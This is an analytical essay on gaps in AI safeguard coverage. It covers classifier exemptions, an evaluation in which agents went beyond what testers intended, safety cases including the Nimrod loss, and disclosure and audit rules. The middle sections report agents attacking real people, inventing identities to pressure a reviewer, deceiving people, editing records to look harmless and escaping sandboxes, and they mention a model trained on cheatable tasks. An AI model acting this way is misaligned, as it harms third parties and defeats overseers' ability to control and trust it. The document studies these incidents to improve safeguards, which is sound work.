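The first row is a gap in subject matter. ASL-3 concerns four kinds of weapon, but the classifiers initially covered only biological ones, and Anthropic was considering whether to extend them. Experts had told the company that a model would contribute most by helping repeatedly over a long period. Within biology, the measures therefore concentrated on jailbreaks that work reliably across many questions, not on blocking every fact a person could easily find elsewhere. Someone who read only that Claude Opus 4 had ASL-3 protections could reasonably have assumed much wider coverage.

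To get an exemption, an organisation must have an established relationship with Anthropic and pass checks on its legitimacy, basic security and record of following the usage policy. Anthropic describes the exemptions as targeted, although it says more broadly in a companion report that some users can access models whose output the classifiers don't restrict. In either case, a check on the customer replaces a check on each request. Vetting can't detect an employee who later misuses the account or a thief who steals the password, so the remaining monitoring is important.

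The third row is partly an inference. Anthropic says that its offline monitoring is "subject to retention and privacy constraints", and a monitor can't read a conversation that the company has deleted. The real-time classifiers can still work for these customers because they act during the conversation. But the threat that most worried Anthropic's experts involves repeated requests over a long time. Each request might look harmless by itself, and without stored records nobody can connect them. A company could reduce this problem by keeping the classifiers' verdicts after deleting the text. Ten borderline verdicts on one account in a month would at least give staff a reason to ask the customer questions.

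For models on other companies' clouds, how much the exemption matters depends on what "technical implementation differences" means. The phrase could refer to different software doing the same job, or to records that arrive a day late or without some details. Anthropic says it aims to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks of discovering a jailbreak. It would help if Anthropic also said whether customers on every cloud get the stronger version at the same time.

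### A flag that also switched off logging

That description of the deployment measures omitted a much larger exemption. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological weapons classifiers did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate their answers to help train them. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on the company's August 2026 risk report.

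The cause was a flag meant for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so the exempt conversations never reached any later review. Anthropic removed one layer for vetted organisations but kept another, whereas this flag left the same gap in both layers.

Vetting was weaker too. Outside vendors screened the contractors, and Anthropic judged that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of these vendors. The risk also grows with the number of exempt people. If one person in 10,000 had hostile intentions (an invented figure), a programme with 100 people would have about a 1% chance of including at least one such person, and a programme with 50,000 would have a chance of over 99%.

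Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to scan everything the contractors and staff had written during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. This is reassuring about how people used the platforms, though it relies on one model's judgement. The scan was possible only because the raw transcripts still existed, and it came too late to stop anything it found.

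### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, has a different kind of exemption. As a trusted tester, it can switch off developers' classifiers to measure what a model can do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes what happened when the institute did this in July 2026 with models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The researchers were comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent looks for something like a protected piece of data. They ran seven models 122 times in total. The developers' cyber classifiers were off, and the agents had open internet access, partly so they could download tools. The agents still had their own training against harmful behaviour, and a sandbox separated them from AISI's other systems. The institute's general security monitoring also remained in place, but the evaluation itself was not monitored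 as it ran.

Across ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. The agent also tried to deceive other people directly, and left messages that later agents found and used. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

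The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. But an alert based on network traffic would not have caught an agent that behaved just as badly over an ordinary connection.

The agents used access that the researchers had given them, whereas OpenAI's had broken out of a sandbox earlier in the month. AISI says that it had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. The exemption on Ariane 5 went wrong in much the same way, because its justification depended on conditions that later changed.

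Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures don't support a reliable estimate of how often the models behave like this, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort and agents that found earlier messages were not acting independently. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had everything they needed.

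### What AISI and Anthropic concluded

AISI concluded that evaluators should have to justify internet access each time, monitor runs in real time, check that tasks are solvable, and assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions. In August, AISI could not say when the agent had understood that its actions were real, but when someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity. This makes the behaviour harder to excuse as a misunderstanding, although an agent that thought it was in an exercise might have done the same.

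Anthropic considered the incident together with three others, in which Claude had gained access to real systems during an outside partner's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security and two faults in the models. One is motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so as to keep believing it is in a simulation. The other is a willingness to do harm in order to finish a narrow task. Motivated reasoning fits the partner's tests better, because in those tests Claude had been told it had no internet access when it did.

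Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks contributed to the summer's incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 tasks that models could complete by cheating. In simulations based partly on those incidents, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but not how much it contributed to the real incidents.

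According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations later found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. The organisations disagree about whether newer models behave better because their training has improved or because they recognise when they are being tested. If it is because they recognise tests, they may not behave as well in real use.

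Both organisations also searched older records. AISI scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic began with about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed transcripts of other runs that turned out to have internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity. The first search had relied on Anthropic's beliefs about which runs were connected, and the incidents had arisen because such beliefs were mistaken.

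### What replaces the classifiers now

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to

- run tests in a hardened sandbox, by default without internet access, and verify this before each evaluation;
- have the model look for ways out of the sandbox first, under close supervision, and confirm that the task is solvable;
- tell the model explicitly what is out of bounds, as an instruction and not as a claim about its surroundings;
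- monitor its reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

The new conditions are much better substitutes for a classifier than trust in the tester, because they limit what an agent can do regardless of the tester's intentions. Vetting guards against customers misusing the model, but at AISI the customer was trustworthy and the harmful actions came from the model. A classifier that blocks malicious code might have stopped some of those actions whoever was responsible, though it might not have recognised an invented identity as a cyberattack.

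These practices did not immediately cover everyone with an exemption. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation for defensive security work, and the invited partners also use it without cyber safeguards. At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing similar practices for these partners. AISI is right that its test did not reflect how the public uses advanced models, since the public gets a related model, Claude Fable 5, with classifiers. The invited partners' setup was closer to the test, but how close depended on the internet access each partner gave its agents.

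### When an exemption is reasonable

The case for exempting researchers is strong because false alarms mostly affect them. WildGuard blocked most of the harmless text requests that looked suspicious, and a vaccine laboratory might send such requests all day. A classifier that ordinary users never notice could make a model useless to that laboratory. Evaluators also need exemptions to measure a model's full capabilities, as OpenAI did in July.

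Privacy is also a good reason for an exemption, though a narrower one. A hospital may not want a supplier to keep its patients' records, and any archive can leak. These concerns justify deleting conversations, but not switching off a classifier that reads them as they happen. Cost is an even weaker reason to exempt whole groups of customers from real-time classifiers, because Anthropic expected the classifiers to add only a moderate amount of computation.

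An exemption should therefore remove no more protection than its purpose requires. AISI needed agents that could attack a simulated network and download tools. It could have allowed connections only to approved sites and added a monitor that alerted staff without blocking anything. On the human feedback platforms, Anthropic stopped both blocking and recording requests. Whatever its reason for no longer blocking them, it did not need to stop recording them.

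Even a well-designed exemption makes results easier to misquote. "AI agents attacked real people in 8% of government tests" would give the right percentage for AISI's 122 runs, but it would mislead a reader about Claude Fable 5, which has classifiers that the tested models lacked. The reverse mistake is more dangerous, because a security company that receives Mythos 5 without classifiers and relies on safety results for Fable 5 will underestimate its own risk. OpenAI found a hundredfold difference between setups, which suggests how large such an error might be.

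Election researchers can avoid the problem fairly easily by sending the same questions through the app and the developer interface on the same day, and publishing both error rates with the number of answers behind each. They would need to repeat the test whenever a company changes either route. For example, Anthropic's new default instructions for voting advice could make its website and developer interface give different answers to questions they used to answer the same way.

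## Coverage in safety cases, from the Nimrod aircraft to AI

A company whose safeguards vary by product and customer has many separate results, such as an error rate for each interface and a list of vetted users. Someone has to decide whether these results together show that the service is safe enough. In some industries, engineers set out the reasoning for that decision in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

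A 1965 British law required safety cases for nuclear installations, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which guides operators of UK military aircraft. Safety cases spread after 1974, when Parliament moved away from prescribing a remedy for each known danger, because such rules could not keep pace with technology. Offshore oil companies have had to write them since the inquiry into the 1988 explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people.

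### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "this service adds very little to the risk of a serious cyberattack". It divides that claim into narrower ones until each is small enough to support with evidence, such as test results or an expert's assessment. It also includes an argument for why the broad claim follows if the narrow ones are true.

A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false, or why the evidence might not support it. Suppose a developer claims that its classifier inspects every image that users send, and offers as evidence a classifier log with 800,000 images from last month. Possible defeaters include:

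- An engineer sends a test image that never appears in the log, so the claim is false.
- The log counts some images twice, so the evidence is wrong.
- The log contains only images that the classifier received, so it can't show whether any failed to arrive. The evidence may be accurate, but it doesn't support the claim.

The developer can answer a defeater with better evidence, narrow the claim, or admit that the doubt remains. To answer the last defeater, it would need an independent count of images.

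The manual distinguishes the safety case, which is the argument, from the safety case report, which summarises it. It warns that a report can exist without an underlying safety case. The Ministry of Defence had learned this from the loss of a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft.

### The hazards that BAE Systems left open

On 2 September 2006, the Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had met a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

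BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the ministry's Nimrod team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. According to the review's executive summary in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, 40% of the hazards were still "Open" and 30% "Unclassified" when BAE handed over its work. The Military Aviation Authority's manual gives the same figure for open hazards but puts unclassified ones at over 30%.

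The two groups overlap, so their figures can't be added to get 70%. At least one hazard, H73, which concerned the risk of fire from the hot pipe, was in both.

The people receiving this work believed it was complete. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the ministry could sign it off. The review found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. For many of these, it had only vaguely recommended more work. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved them without reading any. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The ministry's team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and wrongly classed H73 as "Tolerable".

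The gap was therefore documented, and anyone could have found it by counting the open entries. Jeon's release gate had a similar flaw, because it treated checks without a result as passes.

Some of the material that BAE did complete was wrong. The manual lists several errors:

- According to the safety case, a fire detection and suppression system protected the part of the aircraft where the fire started. There was no such system there.
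- The safety case described the hot pipe as in use only while the engines were starting. Crews routinely used it throughout the flight.
- It relied on insulation around the hot pipes, but the insulation had gaps, and some sections had none.
- It gave the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling as one in a million flying hours. By 2006, operational aircraft were having about one leak a fortnight.

People who flew or repaired the aircraft could have corrected most of these, but they had almost no part in the work. Few people at the Nimrods' base knew the safety case existed.

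Closing every hazard on the list would still not have dealt with the fuel, which the review concluded most probably came from an overflow during air-to-air refuelling. Fuel could leave through a valve, run back along the outside of the aircraft and seep in again through joints further aft. This had happened before, but the safety case did not identify the danger it created beside the hot pipe. A figure such as "60% of hazards closed" would have reflected the unfinished work on the ignition source, which was on the list, but not the missing fuel route.

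### What the review concluded

The review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified both the hot pipe and the refuelling system as fire risks, and that XV230 would not have been lost. This conclusion is counterfactual but plausible, since the design flaws were old and earlier incidents had given warning of them. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted responsibility for failings in its procedures and apologised.

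Much of the failure came from an assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. People who believe this have little reason to read a hazard log closely. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to stop writers from assuming the conclusion. He also wanted the documents to be short and written in-house, with a major role for operators and maintainers.

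The manual also cites a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, that diagrams can make an argument look tidier than it is. A diagram might state that the team has acceptably mitigated all identified hazards and cite the hazard log as proof. For the Nimrod, the log would have disproved the claim. Even if true, such a claim would cover only the hazards that somebody had identified.

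### A safety case for safeguards against misuse

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two main ways AI developers can argue for safety. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks a dangerous capability, so gaps in the safeguards don't matter for that danger. Once the model has the capability, the developer has to argue that the safeguards are good enough.

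In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), including researchers from AISI, worked out an argument of the second kind for a hypothetical developer. They consider misuse by novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The safeguards are refusal training, identity checks, input and output classifiers, account bans, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and daily updates to block the jailbreaks found.

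Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need. A red team then tries to get useful answers, and the developer records how much time each tester spends getting a given number of them. A separate test estimates how long it takes to get a new account after a ban.

The developer puts these times into a model of risk. With the assistant available, expected damage in a year is

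*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt lasting time *t* succeeds, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. Subtracting the damage expected with no assistant gives the risk that the assistant adds.

Safeguards affect this calculation by using up time. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day and needs *E*(*r*) days to get *r* of them past the safeguards, then

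*p*(with safeguards, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days) = *p*(without safeguards, after *r*/*Q* days).

Suppose a project cannot succeed without 150 answers and can get five a day. Without safeguards, the project takes 30 days. If the red team finds that evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the project takes 90 days. Assume, for illustration, that 40% of people would persist for 30 days but only 10% would persist for 90. The safeguards would then prevent three-quarters of the projects that would otherwise have succeeded.

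Now suppose that the red team tested only text, and that a novice can find an unguarded image upload in a day. The project then takes 31 days, and close to 40% of people would persist that long. The developer has underestimated the number of successes by a factor of nearly four because it estimated *E*(*r*) from text rather than image uploads.

### Where the example assumes coverage

Several parts of the example depend on the tested channels matching the deployed ones. Clymer and colleagues include a claim that the safeguards in the evaluation are a conservative stand-in for those in deployment. Their evidence is that, apart from account bans, the two sets of safeguards differ only in how often the developer blocks newly found jailbreaks. They can stipulate this because the example is hypothetical, but a real developer would have to show it for every interface and customer group. The Anthropic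 exemptions show how many differences there can be.

The input classifier is also designed to run on every request, but OpenAI's internal monitoring shows that this can be hard to achieve.

The red team's rules provide some protection, because testers can submit any input they like and must have at least as much access as a novice would. If the product accepts images, a good tester will probably try them. But the argument has no separate claim that the testers tried every channel. A tester with an ordinary account also couldn't find a gap that exists only on another company's cloud or on a platform for contractors.

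The example also includes the claim that the safeguards will stay in place. The evidence is the developer's own commitments and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. But Anthropic's own flag switched off classifiers for its contractors without any outsider being involved.

Clymer and colleagues plan for safeguards getting worse. The red team continues working after release, and the developer has a month to respond when the estimated risk approaches the limit. In their simulation, a jailbreak that defeats everything takes three months to push the risk over the limit, so a month is enough time to respond. But the developer can't respond to a gap it hasn't found. They also call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and say it is better suited to harm that takes a novice weeks of work than to harm that needs only a few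 requests.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* outlines a more general five-step process. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether all this is enough. The evidence can come from attacks on the whole set of safeguards, attacks on single components, or existing collections of test prompts.

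Whether the tests match the deployment matters most between the steps of describing the safeguards and gathering evidence. One of the institute's sample requirements is that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model. This applies to every channel a user has, but tests with typed prompts can support it only for text. The outline has no separate step for comparing the tests with the deployment, so a developer would have to notice this gap when deciding whether the evidence is sufficient.

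### An argument for a fictional service

Suppose a fictional assistant accepts text and images and can use tools, such as a web browser, whose results go back to the model. Harmful items include dangerous requests in text or images, and web pages with hidden instructions for the model. The developer's main claim is that at most 1,000 harmful items succeed in a month, and that no more than 10% succeed in any one channel. The claim includes the 10% limit because attackers can choose their channel.

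Four narrower claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The list of channels is complete | The servers that run the model count 12 million inputs a month, and the guards' logs and the list of exemptions account for all but 300 | Content might reach the model inside an input that the servers count as ordinary text |
| Every listed channel reaches a guard that discriminates there | The developer sends 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless test items through each channel of the live system | The test items might be easier to classify than real ones |
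| Every exemption has a reason, a limit on its risk and an expiry condition | There is one exemption, for images less than 64 pixels wide, and the developer has tested it | An attacker might design a tiny image unlike any in the test |
| Changes to the system reopen the argument | The release system blocks any new model, tool or file type until an engineer has rechecked the affected claims | A supplier might change a tool without telling the developer |

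Tiny images are exempt because the model can't read text in them. The developer put 3,000 harmful requests into tiny images, and none succeeded. By the rule of three, the true success rate for images like these is at most about 0.1%. Users send 20,000 tiny images a month, so at most about 20 could succeed even if every one were harmful. The exemption expires after six months, or earlier if the developer changes the model or the way the service enlarges images.

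| Channel | Harmful items a month | Harmful test items blocked | Harmless test items blocked | Discrimination | Harmful items that succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 9,000 | 95% | 3% | 92 points | 450 |
| Images | 800 | 91% | 6% | 85 points | 72 |
| Tool results | 400 | 91% | 5% | 86 points | 36 |
| Tiny images (exempt) | at most 20,000 | not inspected | not inspected | none | at most 20 |

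The total is 578. If all 300 unexplained inputs were harmful and succeeded, the total would be 878, still under 1,000. The developer counts every item that a guard misses as a success, even though the model would refuse some. The test items also pass through all the layers together, so the developer doesn't have to multiply miss rates as if the layers failed independently.

The margin of error depends on the number of harmful images tested. With 5,000 images, the margin on the 9% miss rate is about 0.8 percentage points, so the rate is probably below the 10% limit. With 1,000 images, the margin would be about 1.8 points, and the developer couldn't rule out a rate above the limit.

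The estimates of how many harmful items people send are probably the weakest figures. If the true numbers in the three inspected channels are twice the estimates, the total is 1,136 and the main claim is false, even if the guards perform exactly as measured.

### Removing the claim about channels

Suppose the developer drops the claim that the list is complete, and so never compares the servers' count with the logs. The service has an old document upload feature that nobody listed, which converts pages into images after the guard has run. Users send 30,000 pages a month this way, 60 of them harmful.

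All 60 harmful pages succeed, so the main claim, which sets a 10% limit, is false. The other three claims remain true. Every listed channel has a working guard, the declared exemption has its reason, limit and expiry condition, and the release system still checks new changes. Every number in the table is also still correct, and the guards inspect about 99.6% of all inputs.

The monthly total rises only to 638, which would not worry anyone looking at the total alone. That depends on attackers not knowing about the upload. Haddon-Cave began his speech with a story about a convent school. A nun had put a note beside a bowl of apples telling pupils to take only one because God was watching. At the other end of the counter, a pupil had left a note beside the cookies telling everyone to take as many as they wanted because God was watching the apples.

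If 382 of the 9,000 harmful text requests, or about 4%, moved to documents, the total would exceed 1,000. If a fifth moved, the total would be 2,348. If the missing claim had been restored, the servers would have counted about 30,300 unexplained inputs instead of 300, and an engineer could have investigated them.

Dropping other claims would cause other failures. Without the claim about discrimination, the developer might use a text-only guard for images, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The log would show a verdict for every image request, but all 800 harmful images would succeed, bringing the total to 1,306. Without the claim about changes, a new model might read tiny images well enough for 40% of harmful ones to succeed, which could mean up to 8,000 in a month. The expiry condition would still be in the records, but nobody would have to act on it, and the exemption would remain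 in place after its justification had lapsed, much as the one on Ariane 5 did.

These numbers are miss rates and counts, which the developer can measure. Some researchers go further and calculate how confident a reader should be in the conclusion. If a developer were 90% confident in each of the four claims, multiplying would give 66% for all four. This assumes that doubts about the claims are unrelated, and the 90% is a guess. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any such technique gives trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually support their technique with an illustrative example that gives a plausible answer. The fictional service is also only an illustration, so it doesn't show that developers who use this structure would find more gaps.

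### Whether safety cases expose gaps or hide them

Nancy Leveson, who worked on the HETE-2 study, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, many people wanted the United States to adopt them for offshore drilling. Leveson worked as an expert for the commission investigating the spill and then wrote a paper on the subject, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). In 2014 Leveson summarised the objections in *NYTimes*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers that began with a newspaper article:

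- People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Reviewers have the same confirmation bias.
- A regulator can't be an expert in every kind of argument that a company might choose to make.
- Checking the arguments takes many skilled people. Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500.
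- Few objective studies have compared safety cases with other kinds of regulation. Some industries with excellent records, such as civil aviation, use prescriptive rules instead.

Leveson also reported that some of the American companies promoting safety cases hoped to avoid the detailed procedures they had to follow. The Nimrod review supports part of the criticism. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that the problems Leveson describes resemble those Haddon-Cave found.

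Defenders of safety cases reply that a company can complete every task that prescriptive rules require without explaining why those tasks are sufficient for its particular project, as Tracy White, an engineer in the same discussion, pointed out. For this reason, Andrew Rae, a safety researcher at York, thought that a properly done safety case should be at least as good as prescription, but he was not convinced that any industry consistently did them properly. He compared safety cases to a car that is very safe below 40 miles an hour but that everyone drives at 50, so at some point its defenders have to stop calling it safe.

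Leveson argued that a required process is immune to confirmation bias because the company doesn't choose which information to give the regulator. Ladkin asked why, if the bias is so serious, the engineers designated to help approve civil aircraft don't suffer from it too. Leveson's claim seems too strong, because people following a required process still make choices. For example, many respondents to the aviation survey had kept structural coverage separate from the tests it was meant to check.

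Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections to safety cases as based on false premises, but they accept confirmation bias as a credible one. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

Nobody in this dispute has strong evidence about which approach prevents more accidents. Comparing accident rates can't settle it, because countries and industries differ in too many other ways. Rae proposed smaller experiments, for example on whether an explicit argument helps reviewers find weaknesses, and whether they find fewer after being told that the system is probably safe. Researchers could run the same experiments on AI safety cases by giving reviewers arguments with a channel deliberately left out.

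Leveson's alternative is prescriptive rules based on historical precedent. These would be hard to apply in full to AI safeguards, because there is little precedent and the products change quickly. But some parts of the safety argument are stable enough to prescribe. A regulator could require every developer to compare its list of channels with an independent count, and to send harmful and harmless test items through each channel. The developer would still have to argue that the results are good enough for its own service. This approach would leave less room for selective argument than a completely free-form case, and a regulator with few experts could check the result more easily.

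Developers can also pay people to disagree with them. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, red-team contractors own no shares in the company and receive bonuses for getting past the safeguards. A developer could pay the same kind of bonus for finding an unlisted channel or an exemption whose reason no longer applies. The Nimrod case shows the limit of this remedy. BAE's reports already recorded the open hazards, but the people who approved the work read the reports carelessly or not at all.

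## Reporting and auditing coverage

A careful reader could have found the Nimrod's open hazards by counting entries in a log. People outside an AI company usually have no such log, so what they know about gaps in its safeguards depends on what the company discloses. California requires large developers to describe how they manage serious risks, and similar laws in New York and Illinois begin to apply in January 2027. The EU has a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI with the same aim. Neither the three state laws nor the Code calls for a list of the channels each safeguard covers.

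### Whether silence about a gap is a breach

Suppose a developer uses classifiers to block help with biological weapons but has never mentioned two exemptions. The classifiers don't inspect images that users upload to the developer's app, and don't run on a platform where contractors rate the model's answers.

| Text | Silence about uploaded images | Silence about the contractors' platform |
| --- | --- | --- |
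| EU Code | Probably a breach towards the regulator, but not towards the public | Probably the same |
| California | Unclear, and depends on what else the developer has said | Unclear, and probably not a breach by itself |
| New York | Unclear, but harder to defend than in California | Unclear |
| Illinois | As in California, with an annual audit from 2028 | As in California, with an annual audit from 2028 |

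The EU Code is voluntary, and companies sign it as one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The part of the Code on severe risks, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, concerns only the most advanced models. The people who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

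Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the Code must send a report to the Commission's AI Office. The report must describe every safety mitigation and its limitations, which should include a classifier's inability to inspect images. It must also describe each version of the model in use, including any the company uses itself, and how the versions' mitigations differ. Under the Code's glossary, versions can differ only in their safeguards, so the contractors' model would probably count as a separate version.

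A company could dispute both points. The Code's only example of a limitation concerns a side effect of training, so the company might argue that "limitation" refers to how well a safeguard works, not to where it is missing. It might also argue that a classifier is part of the service around the model, not part of the model. These arguments look weak because signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing severe risks.

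Exemptions that appear after release are a bigger problem. The company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for safety no longer holds, for example because the model has new tools. But it won't have those grounds if nobody notices that a flag has switched off a classifier. The Code does require companies to state in advance the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their case. The Ariane 5 engineers had no such record for the horizontal bias.

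The Code requires the company to keep a registry of every device and location where it stores model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It does not require a similar registry of the routes by which people and programs reach the model. The closest requirement is that the company give the AI Office, on request, a detailed description of how the model fits into larger systems, but this need only include what the company knows.

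### The three American laws

The state laws are similar. Their main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and concern catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A safeguard gap that lets through wrong voting deadlines would normally be outside their scope.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a framework describing its approach to these risks, and a transparency report with each new model (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's archive of AI laws). The transparency report lists the languages the model supports and its output modalities. The list of modalities would not reveal the gap for images, because a model that reads images and answers in writing would list only text. The list of languages doesn't show which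 ones the safeguards work in.

The contractors' platform may not need a transparency report. The duty applies when a developer deploys a model, and the definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation. Rating answers to help train a model looks like development, and a test like AISI's is evaluation. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use. But the law does not define internal use or require an assessment to list what the developer leaves unmonitored.

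Two other duties could still make the silence unlawful:

- A developer must comply with its own framework. If the framework promises classifiers wherever the model is available, either exemption could break that promise. This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks.
- A developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. "Our classifiers inspect every request" would be false here. "Classifiers protect our models" is harder to judge, because it misleads only by omission.

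The second duty has an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that didn't know about the gap could rely on this exception. A court would then have to decide whether it was reasonable to make the claim without checking which requests reached the classifiers.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same ban and the same list of modalities. But a developer's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, including mitigations, so leaving out all uploaded images would be harder to justify. A developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the Act, and fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Developers must also file a disclosure statement with any information the state office requires.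 The items the Act lists for this statement concern ownership, addresses and contacts, but the office might be able to require a list of channels without a new law.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, when their duty to publish a framework also begins. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework and transparency duties, describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work.

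The audit might still miss both exemptions. If the developer's framework never mentions contractors, an auditor could truthfully report that the developer follows it. An auditor has more room to look for gaps when assessing internal controls, but DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't define "internal controls" beyond mentioning the senior people responsible. The auditor has to describe the information they reviewed but doesn't have to say what they left out.

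### What developers disclose when they release a model

Developers also publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In a typical one, the company condenses its test results into scores or labels, links them to an internal policy, and concludes that release is acceptable. Readers can check that conclusion only if the card lets them follow each step.

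Some of these documents give considerable detail about the setting to which their claims apply. Meta's report on Muse Spark gives the risk before and after safeguards and calls the remaining risk acceptable for use in the Meta AI product, so someone using the model outside that product could see that the conclusion might not apply. OpenAI warns in its o1 card that the released version may perform differently from the near-final version it tested. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro is short, and readers need a separate report to learn how the company reached its safety conclusion.

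In the earlier cases, the most specific disclosures about coverage came from other kinds of document. Anthropic declared several exemptions in its report on the ASL-3 protections, but the contractors' exemption became public in a risk report about four months after the exemption ended. OpenAI gave its 99.9% figure in a post about internal coding agents. To find out what either company's safeguards cover, a customer would have to combine documents with different dates and denominators.

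### How auditors treat what they did not examine

Accountants have well-established ways of reporting exclusions. In the United States, a payroll company, for example, can hire an accounting firm to examine its controls and write a SOC report (System and Organization Controls), which it then shows to customers. If the payroll company rents servers from a supplier, the report can treat the supplier in one of two ways:

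- With the carve-out method, the report identifies the supplier's service but excludes the supplier's own controls. It lists the controls that the payroll company assumes the supplier has, and the auditor checks only how the payroll company oversees the supplier.
- With the inclusive method, the report describes the supplier's relevant controls and the auditor tests them too. This requires the supplier's cooperation.

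An AI developer whose model is also available on a partner's cloud would face the same choice. If its report carved out the partner, the auditor could give a completely favourable opinion without examining any safeguard that the partner runs. The exemption would be declared, and customers would be responsible for reading the scope before relying on the opinion. Customers who use the model through the partner would also need a report from the partner.

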